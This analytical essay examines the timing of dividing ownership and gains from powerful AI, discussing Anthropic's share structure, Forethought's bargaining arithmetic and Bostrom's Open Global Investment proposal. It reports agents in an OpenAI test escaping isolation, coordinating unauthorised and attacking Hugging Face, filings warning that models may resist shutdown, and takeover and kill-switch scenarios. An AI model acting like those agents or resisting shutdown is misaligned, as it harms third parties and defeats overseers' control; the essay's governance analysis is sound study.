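# Dividing ownership and gains from powerful AI before it is under control

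## What is being divided, and what counts as control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, but definitions differ, and a great deal of money can depend on which one is used. Several companies are trying to build it. Their founders, investors and governments are settling who will own it and profit from it before anyone has shown how to keep such a system secure and under control. A settlement here is any arrangement that fixes who will own or benefit from a capability, whether a contract, a share issue, a statute, a treaty or a public pledge.

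The dispute is about when to settle who owns powerful AI and who receives the gains. An early settlement may calm the parties, since people who know they will get a share have less reason to grab one. But it may bring in owners who want the system finished soon, or lock in terms that nobody can change once the dangers are better known. A settlement is premature if the parties make it before control is established and its terms either raise the risk or are hard to correct later. Many early settlements may be harmless by that test, and some may help.

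Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Without stock options and other shares promised to staff, the valuation was about $1.1 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised money in the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors from the United Arab Emirates took part, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Anthropic's revenue at the end of October was running at $81 billion a year, so even on the lower valuation its buyers paid more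 than thirteen times current annual revenue, and much of what they bought is a claim on systems that do not exist yet.

### Three kinds of right

Ownership of an AI system can include several rights, which different parties can hold. Decision rights are the power to decide how people build, use, pause or shut down the system. Income rights are claims on the money it earns, such as shares or a percentage of revenue. Access rights are permission to use the system or its underlying technology.

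Suppose a funder, a laboratory and a state build a powerful AI system together. The funder puts up most of the money and gets 40% of the income but no vote. The laboratory does the work, gets the other 60% and holds all the votes. The state supplies land, electricity and guards. It doesn't want income or a vote, only a guarantee that its agencies can use whatever the laboratory builds. All three could truthfully tell the public that they had secured a stake in the project, but each would mean something different by it.

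The differences become clear when something goes wrong. Suppose the laboratory finds that the system behaves badly in tests and votes to switch it off for a year. The funder loses 40% of a year's income and has no formal way to object. The state, however, has a guarantee of access, which conflicts with the laboratory's power to switch the system off. One of the two rights has to give way, and if the agreement does not say which, the parties will find out during an emergency. An access right that looks modest on paper can therefore work as a partial veto on stopping the system.

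Real companies separate these rights too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, describes five classes of stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board and receives no income. Through a company of their own, the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That share earns nothing, but each founder also owns ordinary stock, which Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* values at more than $18 billion. Employees get a class with votes on only a few matters and no income. Business partners mostly hold shares that earn income but carry no vote. Public shareholders get both income and votes, but all the ordinary shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes and do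 not elect the board's majority.

The separation is less firm than it appears from the list of share classes. A business partner's non-voting shares generally turn into voting ones when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A buyer who wants to know who could halt a dangerous project at Anthropic therefore has to check how the company's governance rules can be changed, as well as the class of each share.

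### What control consists of

A powerful system is under control when it reliably does what its operators authorise, is secure against theft, and is subject to a recognised authority, meaning that the staff, partners, courts and governments concerned accept the same body's right to give it orders. A project can meet one of these conditions without the others; a laboratory might guard a system well, for example, and still not know what it will do next.

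Anthropic's warnings to investors cover the first two. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's statements that its models might "resist shutdown" and act against a user's intent, and that states or insiders might get hold of its secrets, for instance by taking jobs there under false names. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of danger. But the list does show that the company considers these failures possible and has told investors so.

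The third part is the easiest to overlook because in ordinary business nobody doubts who is in charge, but for AI companies there is real doubt. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its tools in certain offensive operations, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. The company thought the decision was its own, but the government was prepared to punish it for refusing. The government did not seize anything, but a system far more powerful than today's would give both sides more reason to dispute who decides how it is used.

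Each part, when it fails, does something different to a share.

Theft can make each party's share less valuable, even if the division stays the same. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. If the invented project described earlier earns $50 billion a year as the only supplier, the funder's 40% share is worth $20 billion. If a rival then runs a stolen copy and undercuts the price, reducing the project's income to $15 billion, the same 40% is worth $6 billion. The state can still use the system but can no longer count on being the only state that does. The laboratory keeps its votes, but a vote to pause binds only its own copy, which may be the worst damage for safety.

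A seizure of authority cancels the funder's 40% share, even if the system still works perfectly and no one else has a copy. Soldiers might take over the building, or a director might use the system itself to escape the control of the board and the government. The share was a promise that a court would enforce against a company, so after a seizure it is worth only what the new controller chooses to pay. An orderly nationalisation could come with compensation, though the state would also have a large say in the price. The laboratory's votes no longer have any effect, and the state keeps its access only if it carried out the seizure.

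If the operators lose control of the system, there may be nothing left to own. Most failures of this kind so far have been small, and a company can survive a misbehaving product. But in a severe case, a system that its operators cannot stop could destroy the company, or the market and legal order that give its shares value. The shares would then be worthless however they had been divided, and people who never held any would suffer along with those who did.

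### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing each one, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. No one had instructed them to attack the company. OpenAI's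 monitoring flagged the agents' activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and OpenAI connected the two on 20 July.

The figures are approximate. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and agreed to let OpenAI redact non-public information. OpenAI stresses that it ran the tests without the safeguards used in its products, and that customer data was not affected. Neither point changes the main fact, and some details in OpenAI's report reflect badly on the company. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages between agents in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to a related test run, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

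The result is mixed across the three parts of control. The first part failed, since the agents did things that nobody had authorised, to a company that had nothing to do with the test. The second part did not strictly fail, because nobody stole a model. But the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and it is hard to be confident that defences which failed from the inside would have stopped a capable thief. The third part held, since OpenAI's staff shut the model down once they decided to, and no one contested their right to do so. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and it delayed its most advanced training runs, one of several pauses by developers that year.

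OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had postponed its own stock-market listing to address safety concerns, Business Today reports. But OpenAI sold shares privately less than four months after the break-in, at a valuation almost 50% higher than in March. The price is not a reliable measure of how investors judged safety, because they were also weighing revenue, competition and the cost of data centres, and OpenAI had to lower its fundraising target. The sale does show that investors were willing to buy a stake in OpenAI's future without waiting for proof of control.

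### How hard each settlement is to undo

Whether it matters that a settlement comes early depends a good deal on whether the parties can change it later. A settlement can be reversible in two senses. The parties may be able to correct the terms together when they learn something new, or one party may be able to escape the terms once it has become strong. A good early settlement would be easy to correct and hard to escape, but none of the usual forms quite achieves both.

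| Form | What it takes to correct the terms | What deters one party from escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A new announcement | Loss of reputation |
| Contract | Consent of the few who signed | Damages, if a court can collect them |
| Statute | A new majority in the legislature, and often compensation if the state takes back property | Courts and police |
| Share issue | Buying the shares back, or a vote under the company's own rules | Company law and the holders' lawsuits |
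| Treaty | Usually the consent of every state that the change would bind | Retaliation by other states |

A pledge is very easy to correct, so it also can't be relied on heavily. A contract between two companies is fairly easy to change, because their lawyers can rewrite it in a month if both sides wish. Treaties are both hard to change and unreliable, because dozens of governments may have to agree to an amendment, while few could stop a powerful state from leaving.

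Shares are the hardest form to undo in ordinary times. A company that sells stock to the public soon has owners who paid earlier owners the full market price and had no part in the original bargain. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its offering for $81.3 billion. Buying them back at that price would cost more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and the holders could refuse to sell. Decision rights are easier to rearrange than income rights if the founding documents allow it, as Anthropic's conversion rules do on a small scale. Granting another right later is also much easier than taking one back, so a cautious party might withhold some at the start.

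All of these deterrents assume that somebody can still enforce them. That assumption is weakest in the case that worries people most.

### Racing and decisive advantage

Racing means moving faster, and with less care, because a rival might arrive first. Even cautious laboratories can end up doing it. Two laboratories may both prefer that everyone spend another year on testing, yet each may skip the year because waiting alone would give up the lead and the world would get an untested system anyway. Mowshowitz describes something similar at Anthropic, which by his reading will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company that believes this has a commercial reason to hurry towards the kind of system that is hardest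 to control.

The strength of that reason depends on how much the winner stands to gain. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take most future resources whatever others do. If the first very powerful system brings such a lead, coming second may be worth almost nothing, and a small gain in speed can seem to justify a large risk. If the lead is modest or short-lived, several developers will prosper and there is less to race for. Nobody knows which is the case. The possibility of a decisive lead gives everyone a motive to agree on shares beforehand, but a winner with such a lead could ignore the agreement.

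There are three main views on when to divide ownership and gains from powerful AI. Some hold that developers and states should agree now on what share each will get, while none of them knows who will win and each has reason to insure itself against losing. Others would issue actual ownership now, to investors and, under several equity proposals from 2026, to the public, so that ownership is widely spread before a few people can take all of it. A third group would secure control before dividing anything, arguing that early owners add pressure to hurry and that a share in a system nobody controls is worth very little.

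## The case for agreeing shares while nobody knows who will win

Some bargains are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. The owner of a wooden house and an insurance company can both gain from a fire policy, because the owner prefers a small certain cost to a small chance of ruin, and the company has enough customers to bear the occasional loss. No company will sell the policy once the house has burned down, so it would be a mistake to wait to see whether there will be a fire before signing.

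Powerful AI is a case of this kind, according to people who want developers and states to agree on their shares now. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that collaboration should start early, while the parties can't tell which of them will gain most from it. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, he also saw that this would be hard, because few people yet thought the project important. For the time being he proposed only a general norm, that whoever develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, should do so for the benefit of all humanity.

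The later *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) explains the economic reasoning more clearly. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, and most people value an extra dollar less the more dollars they already have. So it would generally be to people's advantage to adopt something like an insurance scheme that redistributes some of the gains. The paper argues that largely the same reasoning applies to power, because most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

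The fullest version of the argument is *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, published on 13 March 2026 by Forethought, a research institute. Forethought studies the period in which AI might speed up research so much that a century of technological progress happens in a few years, as described in its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It argues that some deals that would benefit everyone who signs them are possible only while uncertainty remains. Those deals would be lost if people delayed large, lasting decisions until everyone understood the new situation better, as many who take that prospect seriously want to do. The paper considers deals over who gets what share, how much there will be to share, and which moral views turn out to be right.

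### Two powers and 10,000 units

Forethought's main example concerns the United States and China. Suppose each controls 10 units of resources today, and both know that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, with a 50% chance for each. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. Instead of gambling, the two governments could agree now that whoever wins will give the other 5,000 units.

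These options give almost the same amount on average. The gamble averages half of 10,000 plus half of 1, or 5,000.5 units, which is half a unit more than the promise. Both sides might still want the promise because of how much they value each extra unit. Forethought uses logarithmic utility, in which every tenfold increase is worth the same, so a power cares as much about going from 1 unit to 10 as about going from 1,000 to 10,000. One unit gives a utility of 0, 10 units give 1, 100 give 2, and 10,000 give 4.

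The gamble then has an expected utility of 2, the average of 4 and 0. A guaranteed 100 units also has a utility of 2, so each power should be willing to swap its even chance of 10,000 units for any certain amount above 100. The even split offers it 5,000.

Both powers prefer the even split even when the odds are uneven, as long as the United States' probability of winning, *p*, is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Without a deal, the United States has an expected utility of 4*p*, while 5,000 guaranteed units have a utility of about 3.70, so it prefers the split when *p* is below about 0.925. China wins with probability 1 − *p*, so the same calculation for China gives a lower limit of about 0.075.

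Beyond that range a deal is still possible, but the favourite wants more than half. The least a power would accept is 10^(4p) units, where p is its chance of winning. The gain from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both powers get their minimums.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept | Units left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
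| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, both powers would prefer any split from 1% to 99% over the gamble. Both should therefore agree on a split, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which one, and two governments could easily lose the whole 9,800 units if each holds out for the larger part.

The example still holds if the two sides disagree considerably about the odds. Suppose each government is convinced it has a 90% chance of winning. They can't both be right, but each values the gamble at 3,981 units and would still prefer the 5,000 from an even split. Overconfidence prevents the even split only if at least one government puts its own chances above 92%.

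### What waiting costs

Forethought also claims that the expected gain from a deal shrinks with time. Suppose the odds are even today, but a year from now one power will be a 90% favourite, and nobody knows which. A deal would produce a gain of 9,800 units today and 6,016 next year, whichever power becomes the favourite.

Waiting also lowers the expected gain from a deal when one side already leads, though this is less obvious because the next piece of news might bring the odds closer to even and make a deal more valuable. Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, and news will move this to either 95% or 65% with equal probability. A deal today gains about 8,400 units. After the news, it would gain 3,688 at 95% or about 9,580 at 65%, an average of about 6,600. Forethought proves that this holds from any starting odds if both sides are rational and share the same information, because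 their present estimate already reflects everything they expect to learn.

The weaker side can offer the favourite a better share now, since the favourite may be tempted to wait and demand more if its lead grows. The extra share can come out of the gain that delay would destroy, so in principle both should sign at once. Real negotiations are slower and more expensive than that, and the proof leaves out the possibility that, by waiting, the two governments might learn what the resources are worth to them, as well as who is likely to win them.

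### How much rests on risk aversion

The figure of 100 units comes from assuming logarithmic utility. If utility is instead linear, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the one before, the gamble at even odds is worth 5,000.5 units to each power and the even split is worth 5,000, so neither gains from the split. The half-unit difference arises only because the winner's and loser's amounts add up to 10,001. If one power has a 60% chance of winning, it will reject the even split and ask for about 60% of the total. At that division neither side is better off than with the gamble, and no other division makes both better off.

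Square-root utility, a milder form of risk aversion that Forethought uses elsewhere in its appendix, falls between these two cases. With it, the even gamble is worth about 2,550 units, and both powers accept an even split only when each one's chance of winning is between about 0.30 and 0.70. Splitting still brings a gain, but a government convinced that it has an 80% chance of winning would now refuse an even split.

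Nobody has measured how risk-averse states or their leaders are when the stakes are this high. A government that fears for its country's survival probably cares far more about avoiding the worst outcome than about reaching the best, which supports something like logarithmic utility. But a ruler who mainly wants to be ahead of the rival gets little satisfaction from half. Some moral views are also close to linear, since they count a thousand happy lives as a thousand times as good as one. And *Superintelligence 28* reports Bostrom's suggestion that people's appetite for resources may fall off less steeply in future, for instance if resources can buy extra years of life and not just more entertainment than people have time for.

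The result also depends on the assumption that the loser keeps only one unit. If the loser kept 100 units, ten times what it has today, the even gamble would be worth 1,000 units and the range for an even split would narrow to between 0.15 and 0.85. Whether losing would be as bad as Forethought supposes depends largely on how suddenly AI improves. Miles Brundage, in comments accompanying the reading-group notes, pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals assume rapid progress near the end. If progress is slow and gradual, a lead is worth less, and so is insurance against a rival's lead.

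The example also leaves out the danger that makes the timing of a settlement controversial. In Forethought's numbers, somebody always ends up with the 10,000 units. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators lose control of the system, leaving each power with 1 unit with or without a deal. Racing is now worth only 10 guaranteed units to each power, while the promise of an even split is worth about 71, so the promise is still much better. But racing for a system that was sure to stay under control was worth 100, so on these numbers each power would rather race for a safe system than share one that has an even chance of escaping control.

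The 50% figure is made up, and with a smaller risk the order reverses. Still, the arithmetic suggests that an agreement on shares is worth much less if it does nothing about control. Such an agreement may help with control. *Law Following AI 3* raises the hope that two leading nations would split the economic gains and refrain from racing, though how much sharing slows developers down depends on their behaviour, which this arithmetic doesn't cover. Michael Dickens went further in a reply to finm (2026), *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post that summarises the Forethought paper. He wrote that if the two countries are willing to cooperate at all, he would much prefer them to agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely.

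### People outside the bargain

Forethought's general case is that a voluntary deal improves every party's prospects and hurts nobody else. The claim that nobody else gets hurt is doubtful when two states divide most of the future between them. Bostrom and his co-authors borrow the veil of ignorance from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Most countries aren't behind much of a veil, because their governments can be fairly sure that they won't build the first superintelligence. They therefore have little to trade. The last row of the table illustrates this with a party that has a 1% chance of winning and would settle for 1.1 units out of 10,000.

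Yet these countries share the danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still bear part of the risk, and they conclude that fairness entitles her to some of the benefit. Sharing needn't leave the two powers much worse off. If they set aside 5% of the total for everyone else, each would keep 4,750 units, and its utility would drop from 3.70 to 3.68. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. But the two powers can make their deal without setting anything aside for others, and the insurance argument gives them no reason to do so.

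Forethought gives a reason why outsiders might welcome the deal anyway. With two centres of power, people could compare them and perhaps move from one to the other, whereas a single ruler could impose one set of values on everyone. A commenter on the forum post, writing as OscarD, was less confident and thought two camps expanding into space might threaten or fight each other. He preferred one jointly built system in which both countries' values had some weight. That would remove the need to police a border between the camps, but it would also leave no second system to turn to if the joint one went wrong.

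This argument assumes that the winner will share the gains as it promised. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mechanism could make a great power keep such a promise, but says it is fairly unsure.

### Deals over the size of the pie and over moral questions

The other deals in Forethought's paper are mostly between private people. Suppose Annie and Bob don't know whether AI will make the world enormously rich, and both outcomes are equally likely. Each will have 100 units if it does and 10 if it doesn't. Annie doesn't mind risk. Bob has the logarithmic preferences described above, so his gamble is worth only 31.6 guaranteed units to him. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the world becomes rich and that Annie will pay Bob 8 if it doesn't. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's gamble is now worth about 35.5 guaranteed units to him. Farmers do something similar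 when they sell a crop at a fixed price before the harvest.

Deals over moral questions work even if nobody is averse to risk. Suppose Ava believes there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and that if it is, each unit of resources can do a hundred times as much good. Ben attaches no special importance to the theory. Without a deal, each will have 50 units whether or not it is correct. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and Ava's expected good, by her own measure, rises from 545 to about 1,040. The gain comes from a difference in what they value, so it would remain under linear utility, unlike the gain in the great-power example. But Ava cannot get more than Ben has, so with a partner whose resources equal hers, she can at most roughly double her influence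 if the theory is correct.

Somebody has to decide whether the theory is correct. Forethought suggests that Ava and Ben name an AI model in advance, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet, and agree on the question, the date and some tests of the model's fairness. This is the weakest part of the proposal, or at least the part that depends most on AI already being under control. If large fortunes depended on the model's answer, its developer would have a motive to influence that answer, and Ava and Ben would need to know that the model was doing what they had authorised.

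These deals may also be hard to enforce legally, depending on how governments distribute new resources, such as rights to the sun's energy. If governments auction them, people can make the deals with money they already have and leave it with a third party. There is some precedent for auctioning property that nobody used to own. Proposals to auction radio frequencies once struck people as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million. But if governments give everyone a free certificate, most future wealth will arrive as a windfall, and courts in the English and American tradition generally won't enforce a sale of income from a contract that does not exist yet. If nobody may own the new resources, people can trade only their political influence over how others use them.

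### Signing away what one does not understand

The most serious objection to all three kinds of deal is that people would be making them too soon to know what they were giving up. A homeowner who insures a house that never burns hasn't made a mistake. But someone who sells a claim on future wealth because she can't imagine wanting more than she has now, and later discovers many things she would have done with it, reasoned poorly when she sold. Societies forbid children to take on debts or sign long employment contracts for much the same reason, and most adults may be in the position of children before very powerful AI arrives. They might also be unable to earn the money back if machines do most of the work by then.

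Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had never owned shares, and by Forethought's account they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with extreme wealth. Forethought's account is brief and has no figures, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common such an outcome is.

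Two things seem to have gone wrong there. Some sellers presumably didn't know what a voucher might be worth, but a person who did know could still have sold because she needed food that week. The case also differs considerably from the deal between two powers, since the Russian citizens were selling claims outright rather than insuring each other against losing a contest. It counts most directly against letting people sell their share of the future early, however equal the shares were at the start.

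Governments could make the same mistake. They have better advisers, but they would be signing for a billion people or more, over resources that no one has ever used. In other work, Forethought itself recommends caution. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests keeping humanity's options open by, among other things, delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. That is hard to reconcile with a permanent division. But a temporary one may expire just when one side has become strong enough to dictate the new terms, as the paper on early deals acknowledges. This leaves an uncomfortable choice for anyone who wants a long period of reflection before humanity commits itself to anything.

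### Guardrails

One of the safeguards Forethought proposes is a fairly rigorous test of understanding, which people might have to pass before making an early deal. This could stop some careless sales, but somebody would have to decide what counts as understanding, and societies already disagree about that in more familiar matters, such as euthanasia and organ donation. A test would not help poor sellers who understand the deal, and it might favour the kind of insider who did well in Russia. It is also hard to see who could test the president of a great power.

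Another idea is to let a court, or an AI model that the parties choose beforehand, cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. Courts already cancel deals in extreme cases, such as when one party signed under duress. To cancel unwise deals, they would need much broader power, and would have to distinguish real misjudgement from the regret of someone who lost a fair bet. If they often got this wrong, the deals would stop working as insurance, because every loser would have a reason to sue. If the cancellation clause is optional, the people who most need it are probably the least likely to ask for it. Cancelling a deal also requires someone who can take the resources back, which is easier if they are money in a bank than if they are military forces.

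Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on finm's post, suggests a bolder use of the same mechanism, in which the parties would agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people or systems to fill in the terms later. This avoids committing anyone to a foolish number, but it leaves each side less certain of what it will receive, and that certainty was what made insurance attractive.

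Caps look the most promising. Forethought suggests that no individual should be able to stake more than, say, 10% of an eventual claim on future resources, so even the worst possible deal would leave a person with 90%. This cap would not by itself prevent concentration, because a buyer who acquired 10% from everyone would own a tenth of everything. Forethought therefore also mentions a limit on how much any one person may own.

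Forethought has individuals in mind, but the idea also works well for the two powers. Suppose each promises to give the other just 10% of its 10,000 units if it wins. The winner would keep 9,000 and the loser would have 1,001. At even odds, and with logarithmic utility, the deal is worth as much to each power as a guaranteed 3,000 units or so, compared with 100 without the promise and 5,000 for an even split. Even a power with a 98% chance of winning would gain by making the promise. Most of the benefit of insurance comes from not being left with almost nothing, and a small share is enough for that. It also leaves nine-tenths of the resources for people to divide later, when they know more about them. But the winner alone would decide how to use that nine-tenths.

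## The case for issuing ownership now, to investors and to the public

The deals in the previous section would pay out only after somebody had won. A shareholder, by contrast, owns the share from the day the company issues it, and can sell it or ask a court to protect it. Some people want investors all over the world to own shares in AI companies soon, because building powerful AI takes a great deal of money years before it earns any. Others want the public to own part of these companies, and expect the companies to agree more readily before they have made a fortune.

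The case for issuing ownership to investors now is that clear, well-protected claims make a project cheaper to fund. Suppose a laboratory needs $100 billion now and has a one-in-five chance of becoming a company worth $5 trillion, but will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring interest, an investor who cares only about the expected return will want at least 10% of the company. If the investor also sees an even chance that a government or the founders will take the share away after a success, the laboratory has to offer 20%. Well-protected claims also help the project go faster, which is an advantage only if speed is safe.

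### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes a scheme in which one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals of the host country. The host, which he generally assumes to be the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product. But it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom thinks the present situation is already roughly like this, so his proposal is partly an argument for leaving things alone, and in particular for resisting a state takeover.

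Bostrom describes in most detail a version with a single American company, AGI Corp. It trades on a stock exchange, and foreign states can buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each. The US government might give the company a large lead by subsidising it, limiting rivals' access to advanced chips, and letting it buy competitors. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies and no such government help, and he doesn't favour either version.

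AGI Corp might sell shares with one vote, ten votes or a thousand votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the other two kinds might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Suppose it issued 900 shares with one vote, 90 with ten and 10 with a thousand. The owners of the thousand-vote shares would receive 1% of the income and hold 85% of the votes. The owners of the one-vote shares would receive 90% of the income and hold less than 8% of the votes. Bostrom would like both income and votes to be widely spread, but selling shares to the whole world guarantees, at most, that income will be.

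When Bostrom wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares only privately, mainly to large investors. Anthropic's listing moved the industry closer to his model in one limited respect, by letting ordinary investors own part of the company too, though the founders can still outvote them on general matters.

### Why a company and not a new international body

The main alternative Bostrom has in mind is an international project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues for one that has a monopoly on AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The proposed design draws heavily on Intelsat, a consortium of states that built a satellite network.

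Bostrom accepts that an international project could be fairer than his model, but he objects mainly that it would come too late, if at all. States would have to negotiate a treaty, find very large sums and run an untested kind of organisation, and the companies now in the lead would probably oppose it. A company can raise private money by selling shares under existing law, and states can add a treaty later if they agree on one. An international project would also be hard to guard against spies if its staff came from nearly 200 countries and some had diplomatic protection.

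Such a project also wouldn't stop anyone else from building AGI unless every capable state shut down its own efforts. Bostrom suspects that states ready to do this might be equally ready to rely on a shared company. This is one of his weaker arguments, and he partly withdraws it. China might give up its projects for a body it helped to govern but refuse to do so for an American corporation in which it could only buy shares.

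Tax gives other countries another reason to prefer a joint body. The American federal tax on company profits is 21%, so Washington would collect 21% of AGI Corp's profits without buying any shares. A foreign state that bought the full 20% would have a claim on a fifth of the remaining 79%, or just under 16% of the profits. The United States could offer foreign investors a tax concession, but Bostrom thinks they would be more likely to get good terms from something like Intelsat.

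Much of Bostrom's case depends on the self-interest of powerful people. When a multinational company builds something expensive in a country with unreliable courts, it sometimes takes on prominent local families as partners, because a government is less likely to seize what its friends own. Bostrom hopes that politicians and wealthy investors with shares in AGI Corp would defend it in the same way. They might also oppose a pause for safety, which would be a serious drawback.

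In a revised version of the proposal, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, Bostrom wrote that he put the model forward without a very high level of conviction, so that people could compare it with others. He intends it only for the years before full superintelligence. He also concedes that the chance to buy shares is certainly not enough today to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though it might make them hurry a little less.

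The model adds fairly little to existing knowledge about how to control AI. A commenter on the forum complained that it offered no solution to an AGI that tries to take over the world on its own initiative. Bostrom agreed that it doesn't particularly address this, and replied that every other model has the same problem. He sees one advantage over a state project, which is that the company can decline to build or release a system and the government can also forbid it. That helps if at least one of them is cautious and well informed, but not if both wrongly believe a system is safe.

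### People who cannot afford a share

Wide shareholding leaves out anyone who has nothing to invest. Bostrom admits this and asks what the realistic alternative would be. He uses the Gini coefficient to compare his model with a nationalised American project. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He guesses that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92. For the nationalised project it would be 0.96, even if every American had an equal part, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would have nothing.

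The United States could reverse this result by giving the rest of the world a small share of the project's income. If it gave about 4%, in equal amounts per person, the coefficient would fall to 0.92, and with about 6% it would fall to 0.90. Bostrom notes that many governments would tax the income from a company with worldwide owners, which would spread the income further and strengthens his case. But he also assumes that people would own AI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general, and ownership of these companies starts out more concentrated. Anthropic's seven founders together hold roughly 8% of the company, based on the value of their stock at the listing.

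Voting is a further difficulty, because many people own shares only through funds, whose managers usually cast the votes. Three asset managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies, according to research that Bostrom cites. He compares them with elected politicians, who also decide on behalf of many others. But politicians must win elections in which everyone's vote counts equally, while an asset manager's power grows with the money clients entrust to it.

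Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. These buyers would pay the market price, which already includes the growth that other investors expect. If AI companies do no better than investors now expect, a poor country's fund would have earned about as much by investing elsewhere.

### Whether the owners deserve it, and whether they can keep it

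One forum commenter had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, to avoid contributing to the risk of catastrophe. The commenter objected that Bostrom's scheme makes the enormous gains of founders and early investors look legitimate, when in the commenter's view these people have made the world less safe. Bostrom answered that the economy seldom ties rewards to such effects, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the largest gains, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation and would not fit the scheme.

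This seems a fair answer for existing investments. It is less convincing for future ones, because a government can change the terms on which companies sell new shares without confiscating anything.

A shareholder also needs some assurance that the host will keep its promise. Bostrom's revised paper argues that American property law offers more assurance than a treaty. If Congress passes a statute that overrides an earlier treaty, the other party has no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it too.

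History is less reassuring than the legal rule. In 1876 and 1877 the American military seized the Black Hills of South Dakota, which an 1868 treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux Nation. Bostrom uses the case to show that treaties are fragile, but it also shows how compensation works in practice. The Supreme Court did not award the Sioux compensation until 1980, and they have refused the $100 million because they want the land. American sanctions laws also let the government freeze foreigners' assets in an emergency. In a conflict with the United States, a Chinese state fund would need protection more than any other shareholder, but it would probably be the least likely to get it.

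Another commenter doubted that the model would work in China, where courts and company law protect investors less. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would count as an example of his model only if its foreign shareholders had reasonably reliable protection. His reply is consistent, but defining the model this way doesn't give investors that protection.

Some of his remedies are physical. AGI Corp could keep data centres and trained models in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. Or foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys and send regular messages to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries withholding their messages to shut the data centres down.

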